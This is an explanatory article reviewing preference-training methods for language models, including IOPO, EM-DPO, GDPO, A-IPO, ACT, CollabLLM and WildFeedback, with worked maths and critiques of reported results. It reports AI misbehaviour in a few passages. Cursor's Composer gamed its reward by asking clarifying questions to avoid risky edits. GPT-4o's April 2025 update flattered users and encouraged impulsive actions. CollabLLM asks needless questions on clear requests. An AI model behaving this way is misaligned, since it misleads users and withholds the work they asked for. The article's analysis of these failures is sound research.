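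Comparisons also record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so training would teach the model to omit it. The team proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

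Developers can detect signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half. It explained only 53% when the team mixed the two halves without marking which was which.

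The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide distribution is a sign that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show what a particular user meant.

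### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

The simplest remedy is to put the intent in the prompt. A model can still learn to ignore it, because the chosen answer is often better for reasons unrelated to the details of the instruction. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with pairs of instructions that differ slightly in their constraints, such as the required format. Each instruction has its own answer, which is wrong for the other instruction. Neither answer is better overall, so the model has to use the constraint to tell which one to prefer.

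The published loss for input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) has eight log-ratio terms, but they simplify to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_1 + m_2)$$

where m₁ is the ordinary DPO margin for the first instruction and m₂ the one for the second. Ordinary DPO on the same data would use −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂). The difference is that IOPO lets one margin make up for the other. Margins of 3 and −1 give the same IOPO loss as margins of 1 and 1, about 0.13, even though the model has the second instruction wrong. With DPO, the loss is 1.36 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

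The researchers used Qwen2-72B to write about 119,000 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each, then trained two smaller models. They also ran ordinary DPO on the paired instructions, which separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. The table gives strict accuracy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
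|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| DPO, standard pairs | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| DPO, paired instructions | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 |

Almost all of IOPO's advantage over standard DPO came from the paired instructions for Llama, and a little over half for Qwen. On the team's own test of instructions with several constraints, IOPO, standard DPO and DPO on paired instructions scored within two points of each other for both models. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26, so DPO on paired instructions looks like the more efficient choice.

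This kind of data teaches a model to follow constraints that the user states, but it doesn't help when the user leaves out the important constraint.

### Learning groups of users

If the same person labels several pairs, their other choices are evidence of what they want. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this in EM-DPO, which trains a separate copy of the model for each of K groups without knowing who belongs to which. Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that annotator i belongs to group k:

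$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}$$

η is the estimated size of a group, and P is the probability that the group's copy of the model gives to a choice. The second step trains each copy with DPO, weighting every annotator's pairs by γ. In the example with 60% and 40%, someone who picks B once has a 0.38/0.41 ≈ 93% chance of belonging to the group that means B. A second such choice raises this to 99.6%. The method assumes that people stay in their group, so it suits lasting preferences better than the meaning of a single request.

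Those percentages also assume the groups are known. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that asking each person to choose once between two answers is not enough to identify them. If half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every comparison comes out at 50%, just as it would if nobody had a preference. A choice between three answers can reveal the split. Suppose one group gives three answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. The middle answer then wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody had a preference. The general proof for three answers assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that the answers vary enough to separate those features. Many varied two-way choices from each person would also reveal the groups.

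The experiments give limited support. In one experiment, three synthetic personalities made one choice each, and two of them had exactly opposite tastes. When the choice had three options instead of two, EM-DPO's accuracy on these two personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Training with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. In another experiment, the team simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO had larger margins than a single DPO model in all four countries, but it was more accurate in only two.

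EM-DPO also doesn't determine which copy should answer a new user. Chidambaram and colleagues offer a single compromise model, trained to keep the worst-off group's loss of reward small. That is fairer than following the majority, but the model still can't tell which group the user belongs to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* criticises the method as complex and lacking guarantees.

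Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, have a different goal, which is for a model's answers to vary as much as a population's opinions do. In their group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), the model first writes a token for a belief, such as "very bad job", and then an answer that expresses it. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}\big(p_\theta(b\mid x),\, p^*(b\mid x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, b)$$

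The first part fits the model's belief probabilities to the real distribution p*, for example from a national survey. The second is ordinary DPO with the belief b added to the prompt, so people with opposite beliefs no longer push the probability of the same answer in opposite directions.

With ordinary DPO, the margins for the least common beliefs were negative and kept falling during training, but with GDPO they rose. On US survey questions, the distance between the belief distribution of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and the real one was 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning alone, where zero is a perfect match. DPO increased the distance to 0.35, while GDPO reduced it to 0.07. GDPO needs a separate model for each population and data with explicit beliefs, which most preference datasets lack.

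Matching a population's opinions is also different from answering one person. If 60% of people mean A and 40% mean B, a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, whoever is asking, would give people the answer they meant in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always writes A would do so in 60%. GDPO therefore suits jobs such as simulating survey responses. To answer an individual, the model needs some evidence about which belief that person holds.

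### Inferring the intent from the prompt

*A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) looks for that evidence in the prompt itself. Its method, adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation, adds an intention module to DPO. A language model splits the prompt into sub-questions, a search finds related passages in Wikipedia, and a fact-checker keeps only the statements it can verify. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, then uses the prompt and this material to assign a probability to each intent on a fixed list. The answering model receives the result as an extra input.

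The published loss, for one pair and one inferred intent I, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{A-IPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_I) - \lambda\,\Delta + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \Delta = \text{sim}(y_w, I) - \text{sim}(y_l, I)$$

where m_I is the DPO margin when the trained model and the reference model both receive the intent. The similarity term Δ measures how much better the chosen answer matches the intent than the rejected one does. The last term keeps the module's probabilities q close to a prior distribution p. Wang and colleagues' central claim is that the similarity term increases the margin and so makes the model follow the user's intent more robustly.

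### What the similarity term actually trains

In the published loss, the similarity term Δ is outside the sigmoid. The two answers in a pair are fixed texts, so their similarity to a given intent doesn't depend on the answering model's parameters, and the gradient of Δ with respect to those parameters is zero. Δ could still train the intention module, and so change the intent that the answering model receives. But the appendix describes only the classification loss and the KL term as updating the module, in which case Δ would train nothing.

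The proof that the margin increases uses a different formula, with the term inside the sigmoid. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_I - \lambda\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,I) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,I)\big]$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO, so each pair still pushes the model in the same direction, and only the weight changes. At the start of training, m_I is zero and the DPO weight is 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the weight falls to 0.45 if the chosen answer matches the intent better by 0.4, and rises to 0.55 if the rejected answer does. The model therefore learns less from the pairs in which the chosen answer fits the intent best, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

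The final margin changes in the same way. When users who share an intent pick the chosen answer 95% of the time, the loss is lowest when m_I + λΔ = 2.94. This total is no larger than with DPO, and if λΔ is 0.2, the answering model needs a margin of only 2.74. The paper's first theorem implies the same, because its model fits the reward minus the similarity term. Subtracting λΔ inside the sigmoid would instead require a larger margin on pairs where the chosen answer fits the intent better.

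The appendix doesn't resolve the conflict between the two formulas. Its derivation puts the similarity term outside the sigmoid, even in the formula for a probability. That probability can then exceed one, since a sigmoid of 0.9 plus a similarity term of 0.2 gives 1.1. In the appendix's later results, the term is inside the sigmoid. The section on training settings refers back to the main text for the loss, so the experiments may have used either version. The paper also supports its claim with a graph of margins during training, but those margins include λΔ, so part of the increase comes from λΔ itself.

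### The reported gains

Wang and colleagues tested A-IPO on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, both small, old models, with three benchmarks that they built or extended themselves:

- **REAL-PREF** has 7,303 examples covering 231 intents in areas such as food, religion and music. GPT-4 received an intent and wrote a question that hints at it, an answer that respects it and an answer that ignores it.
- **ATTACK-PREF** has 6,758 factual questions with an irrelevant one added, such as whether elephants fly. The model should answer only the main question.
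- **GlobalOpinionQA-Ext** turns US survey questions into conversations. The preferred answer is always the most popular one, so the benchmark can't show whether a model serves people with minority views.

REAL-PREF suits the method unusually well because each question has one intent from a known list, and only one of its two answers respects that intent. Real requests rarely come with a list of possible intents.

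The abstract reports gains of up to 24.8 points in win rate on REAL-PREF, but this is relative to the untrained model. The gain over DPO is less than half as large. The win rates below come from GPT-4, which compared each model's answers with the reference answers in the test set:

| Training | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 29.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 38.6 |
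| DPO | 58.6 | 31.9 |
| GDPO | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| A-IPO, same average intent for every prompt | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| A-IPO, no similarity term | 62.1 | 40.2 |
| A-IPO | 68.1 | 41.6 |

On GPT-2 Large, A-IPO did no better than DPO when it used the same average intent for every prompt, so inferring each prompt's intent seems to matter for that model. On Pythia, A-IPO with the average intent beat DPO by 6.8 points, and inferring the intent added only another 2.9. DPO also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on Pythia, which suggests a poor DPO run. With 731 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

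The similarity term appears to add 6.0 points on GPT-2 Large, which is surprising if it doesn't train the answering model. It may have trained the intention module after all. Removing the term lowered the intention-consistency score, which measures how often the predicted intent matches the real one, from 92.2% to 85.1% on GPT-2 Large and from 87.5% to 67.8% on Pythia. But this score is hard to interpret because the paper also reports it for DPO, which has no intention module.

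On ATTACK-PREF, A-IPO resisted the irrelevant question 73.5% of the time with GPT-2 Large, compared with 66.8% for DPO. With Pythia, the figures were 71.6% and 41.1%. Splitting a prompt into sub-questions should make an irrelevant one easier to spot, so some of this gain may come from the extra processing rather than the loss. Giving an ordinary DPO model the same processed prompt would help test this.

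### When the inferred intent is wrong

Errors in the inferred intent do harm both during and after training. Suppose the module is right for 90% of the training pairs it labels as meaning A. A then wins 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of those comparisons, and the learned margin falls from 2.94 to 1.82, still well above the 0.36 that DPO learns without inferred intent. A wrong inference after training is worse for the user, because the model then prefers the wrong answer by the full learned margin.

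Average accuracy can hide which users these errors affect. If the module inferred the correct intent for all of the 60% who mean A and three quarters of the 40% who mean B, it would be 90% accurate overall but wrong for a quarter of those who mean B. Wang and colleagues report accuracy of 90.2% to 94.0% across the six areas of REAL-PREF, with the lowest for religion, but don't compare accuracy on common and rare intents. They acknowledge that the module may not work well on highly ambiguous prompts, where inferring the intent would help most.

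The paper's leading example shows another risk. The question is which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and the module uses the name as a clue that he may be Muslim and so unlikely to drink alcohol. One of the module's prompts warns against assuming a person's religion or behaviour from their name alone, and the ethics statement says that wrong inferences could reinforce stereotypes. The example also confuses the user's intent with facts about someone else. The person asking wants to know the likely cause, whatever Ali Khalid's religion is.

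The module's probabilities could help limit the damage. When two intents are about equally likely, the model can cover both in its answer or ask the user which they meant.

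## Learning from clarifying questions and users' reactions

A-IPO infers the user's intent from the prompt. A model can instead ask the user, or developers can train it on how users react to its answers. Both approaches use information that the prompt lacks, but standard preference data captures little of it because annotators compare single replies.

### Why annotators prefer a guess

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this labelling practice is why models rarely ask for clarification. Suppose someone wants to know who won last year's football final. One reply names the Super Bowl winner, and another asks whether the person means American football or soccer. Naming the winner looks like a complete answer, especially to an annotator who also thinks of American football. The, clarifying question doesn't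 answer anything, and its value depends on the rest of the conversation, which the annotator never sees.

The alternative is to let the conversation continue until the user has an answer, then compare the outcomes. Suppose a share p of the people who send a request mean A. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing A is worth p on average. If the model asks first, it gives the correct answer with probability q, and the extra turn costs the user c. Asking is then worth q − c. Here are the values with q = 0.95 and c = 0.1:

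| Share who mean A | Guess A | Ask, then answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 | Equal |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | Guess |

The threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer is worth −L instead of zero, asking wins when

$$(q-p)(1+L) > c$$

With L = 3, which might suit a model that is about to delete files, asking wins until 92.5% of people mean A.

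Letting the conversation continue doesn't by itself change the label, though. When 60% of people mean A, those people get the right answer either way and prefer the guess because it saves a turn, so the guess still wins a majority vote. As in the Pell Grant example, the minority's larger gain from a clarifying question affects the label only if the label reflects the average value of each outcome.

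### Labels from simulated future turns

Zhang and colleagues' method does average the outcomes. It uses factual questions with one or more accepted answers and makes preference pairs in five steps:

1. Fine-tuned models write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each accepted answer, a simulated user who has that answer in mind replies to each clarifying question.
3. Another model reads the exchange and gives a final answer.
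4. A clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share whose expected answer it matches.
5. The scores determine the chosen and rejected outputs for DPO. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

The tie rule is meant to prevent needless questions, but it only penalises the extra turn slightly. In the example above, asking would be preferred until 95% of people meant A, instead of 85%. The method also creates one simulated user per accepted answer, however rare the meaning behind it. With two meanings, a guess therefore scores 0.5 whether 60% or 95% of real users mean A.

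The researchers trained three models on questions that people had typed into Google and tested them on 1,960 others, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of expected answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are right.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
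| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, DPO with future-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-turn reward model was worse at picking useful clarifying questions than a method based on the final answer. It only compared clarifying questions with each other, so the results don't show whether it scores guesses above questions.

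Some of the gains look suspicious. When Llama 2 always asked a clarifying question, its score rose more on unambiguous questions (from 25.4 to 38.3) than on ambiguous ones (from 16.8 to 28.2). Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear, but a likelier explanation is that the simulated user already knows the answer. The team threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give a strong hint. A real person asking who won a match can say which match they mean, but can't hint at the winner.

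The models also had trouble deciding when to ask. Llama 2 asked a clarifying question about 56% of the time, and its choices agreed with human judgments of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. Its choices still led to slightly better answers than random ones, with an F1 of 24.3 compared with 23.4. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking about an ambiguous request is pointless if the model can't use the reply, so human judgments of ambiguity aren't a perfect guide to when it should ask.

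### ACT

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) more directly train the decision to ask. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from existing conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled "clarify" or "answer". The original turn is the chosen output, and Google's Gemini Ultra writes a rejected output that does the opposite. For example, if the original assistant asked which year the user meant, the rejected output guesses a year.

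During training, ACT updates these pairs with the model's own replies:

1. The model writes a reply. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, this reply becomes the rejected output.
2. If it takes the right action, the conversation continues, with Gemini playing the user until the model gives an answer.
3. If the final answer is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the chosen output. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
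4. The model takes a DPO step on the updated pair.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 50 to 250 conversations about financial tables, reading passages or databases. In one test, the user asked for a company's total liabilities without giving a year. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the 2019 figure. The model trained with ACT asked which year, and the simulated user said 2018.

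Experiments with 50 financial conversations show what each part of ACT contributes. The first column of scores averages two F1 scores, one for asking and one for answering, so a model can't do well by always taking the more common action. The other two columns measure how well the final answer matches the correct one.

| Training | Decision to ask | Final answer, all requests | Final answer after a question |
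|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's answers over a weaker model's | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| DPO on ask-or-answer pairs | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Contrasting the two actions improved the decision to ask, and adding the model's own replies improved it further. Simulating the rest of the conversation had little effect on that decision but raised the quality of answers given after a clarifying question by 7.1 points. Across all requests, ACT's final answers were barely better than those from supervised fine-tuning, probably because most requests didn't need a clarifying question.

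ACT's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is largest when training conversations are scarce. After training on 50 conversations, the ACT model eventually wrote a correct query for 43.6% of requests on the database task, compared with 21.9% for supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%.

The reading task shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model decides when to ask. With 250 conversations, the standard DPO model took the right action 88.0% of the time, but its decision score was only 46.8. If 88% of requests were clear, a model that never asked would get nearly the same results. ACT's decision score was not much better, at 53.3.

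The user simulated by Gemini works from a summary of what the real user wanted or, in the database task, from the correct query. Its goal is therefore always clear, while a real user may not know what they want. Chen and colleagues also warn that ACT treats the labels in its data as correct, so noisy conversations can teach it to ask needless questions. In an existing database dataset, they found an assistant asking for clarification before the user had requested anything.

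### CollabLLM

Zhang and colleagues' method and ACT both choose between asking and answering. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score any kind of reply by its effect on the conversation that follows:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1) + \text{judge's score}$$

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal and f is a simulated continuation in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The token term counts what the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. A short question can therefore reduce the total number of tokens if it prevents a long, useless draft. The last term is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is.

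In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another asks about such details first. A judge that assessed each reply alone preferred the code, while the reward based on later turns favoured the question.

Wu and colleagues ranked sampled replies by this reward to make preference pairs, then trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. Offline DPO used conversations generated in advance, while in online DPO and PPO the model took part in new simulations as it trained. The tasks were writing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches a target article, and the last column shows a model judge's average interactivity rating across the three tasks.

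| Model | Documents, BLEU | Code, % passing | Maths, % correct | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37.3 |
| Original, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 56.9 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 59.6 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68.0 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on maths. But the differences are small for tests of this size. The maths task used 200 problems, and online DPO solved only two more than offline DPO. Online DPO also started from the offline DPO model, so it had more training. Its clearest advantage is in interactivity, which was part of the training reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that online training makes DPO better at helping users complete tasks.

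CollabLLM also asks many needless questions. Wu and colleagues trained a version with online DPO on coding, then tested it without further training on questions about reading passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, compared with 9.6%. If 10 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about 5 of them and on about 25 of the 90 clear ones.

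In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People took longest with the third assistant, the original model prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating the same questions. People also complained that CollabLLM made them repeat information. Every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show how CollabLLM would do with someone who wanted a quick answer.

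### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users make these methods affordable, but they are easier to work with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two in customer service. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of real customers' messages. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at the start and stay patient when the agent made mistakes.

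In the worked example, a simulated user who always replies fully and patiently makes q too high and c too low, and both errors favour asking. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes simulated users as too predictable and cooperative, and examines how the choice of simulator affects the assistant's later work with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more positive, concluding that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation. These findings are compatible, since a simulator could rank assistants correctly while overstating how well they all do. Training with a simulator is riskier than evaluating with one because the model can adapt to patterns in the simulator's replies.

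Despite this bias towards asking, recent models still rarely ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested seven models, including three closed frontier models, on queries with missing information. Even on the vaguest queries, no model asked a question more than 11% of the time. Training a Qwen3.5 model with a form of GRPO that rewards informative questions made it ask much more often on vague queries. It asked on only 5.2% of complete queries, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. CollabLLM asked needless questions far more often, though on a different test.

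*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also found that training helped models ask better questions. When the models could decide how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered less of the missing information than when they had to ask a fixed number. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage when the test users were impatient too.

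Models can still exploit a badly designed reward when the feedback comes from real users. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer model with reinforcement learning on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It therefore learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

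### Turning complaints into pairs

Developers can also learn from what users say after an unsatisfactory answer. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to find messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks, corrections and requests for revision. About 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained such feedback, and dissatisfaction was more than three times as common as satisfaction.

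When a user complains that an answer is too long, for example, the conversation up to that answer becomes the prompt, and the answer becomes the rejected output. GPT-4o summarises the complaint as a preference for concise answers, then uses the summary to write the chosen output. It also receives an instruction to keep the response safe, because some users want harmful content. This method produced 20,281 preference pairs.

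These rejected answers came from ChatGPT, so the pairs are off-policy. In an on-policy version, the model being trained writes both answers and sees the summary only when writing the chosen one. Smaller models were worse at following the summaries. Their chosen answers matched the user's preference only about half the time, compared with over 70% for GPT-4o, so the team discarded the on-policy pairs whose chosen answers did not match.

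Shi and colleagues trained three models with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. For comparison, they made similar datasets from UltraFeedback prompts, with new answers from the same models and GPT-4o choosing the better one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |
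| UltraFeedback, on-policy | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |

WildFeedback outperformed UltraFeedback in five of six comparisons, mostly by about two points, which doesn't quite support the paper's claim that it does so consistently. On a test made from other users' complaints, Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4o version of WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% to 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw what the original user had wanted.

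The main weakness is that the summary isn't part of the training prompt. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the pair teaches the model to prefer a vegan recipe for anyone who sends the first message. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and measures how common the problem is. In its sample of conversations, a Gemini model judged that only 47.9% of negative feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the judgments they checked.

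### How noisy is user feedback?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found several other sources of noise, including errors in detecting feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message in 108 conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4o did better in the WildFeedback study, but its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was only moderate.

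Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, and some users praised the model for helping with harmful requests. Training on all praised answers would reinforce such help. Complaints usually concerned poor answers, and refusals made up less than 3% of responses.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, either from scratch or using the complaint. They trained two models on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, and also tried KTO, which used the original praised and criticised answers. They didn't test DPO. These are the results with data from WildChat:

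| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

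Training on answers that used the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has short questions. On WildBench, which has longer, more detailed ones, it did worse than training on either kind of answer written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Training on answers to random prompts also improved results, which shows that much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. The GPT-4o version of WildFeedback may benefit in the same way, since GPT-4o wrote its chosen answers, while the rejected ones came from the ChatGPT models that users had complained about.

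Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because model judges miss the improvements. They introduced errors into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect, then asked two models to improve the answers with or without feedback. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. The larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it.

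They then looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. In real conversations, a Gemini judge preferred that version in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. However, a model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and its decisions in real conversations agreed only weakly with human ones. The evidence from the artificial errors is stronger. The judge preferred the corrected answer to those errors in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one.

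This could explain why, in Liu and colleagues' results, a reward model that hadn't seen the complaint preferred the answer addressing it only 19% of the time. It doesn't easily explain the lower WildBench scores, because those questions were new and the judge had no earlier complaint to miss. Feedback can clearly help correct a particular answer, but training on that correction may not improve answers for other users.

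*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages instead of preference pairs. It uses each message to assess the model's previous answer in hindsight, and lowers the probability of the parts that the message suggests were wrong. Filtering for conversations with clear feedback gave better results, but training on unfiltered ones didn't cause widespread losses in performance. The method works best when the model can already interpret follow-up messages reliably.

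### When users approve of the wrong answer

Even when developers detect feedback accurately, what users approve of can differ from what they intend. Someone who asks whether to quit their job probably wants to make a good decision, but may give a thumbs-up to an answer that simply agrees with them. OpenAI ran into this problem when an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

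OpenAI trained the model using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, so the episode did not test DPO. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

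The tests before release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

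In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Scoring whole conversations could help if a user later regrets taking bad advice and says so, but not if the score still measures the user's approval and the user remains pleased. DPO will also train a model to flatter if users consistently prefer flattery and their ratings label the preference pairs. WildFeedback's instruction to keep answers safe probably wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural problems even if user tests looked good.

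## Deriving a preference loss for image diffusion models

Preference pairs for image generators look much like those for language models, with a prompt, a chosen image and a rejected one. The DPO loss is harder to adapt because it needs log probabilities, which are impractical to compute for a diffusion model. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diffusion-DPO, which uses denoising errors instead. Most later work on preference training for images starts from this method.

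### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with random noise. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, the noisy image at step t is

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$$

As t goes from 0 to T, often 1,000, the image's share a_t shrinks and the noise's share b_t grows, until almost only noise remains. The network predicts the noise ε from the noisy image x_t, the step number t and the prompt c. Training minimises the denoising error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖². Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of these experiments, works on a compressed version of the image. Version 1.5 compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to 16,384 numbers.

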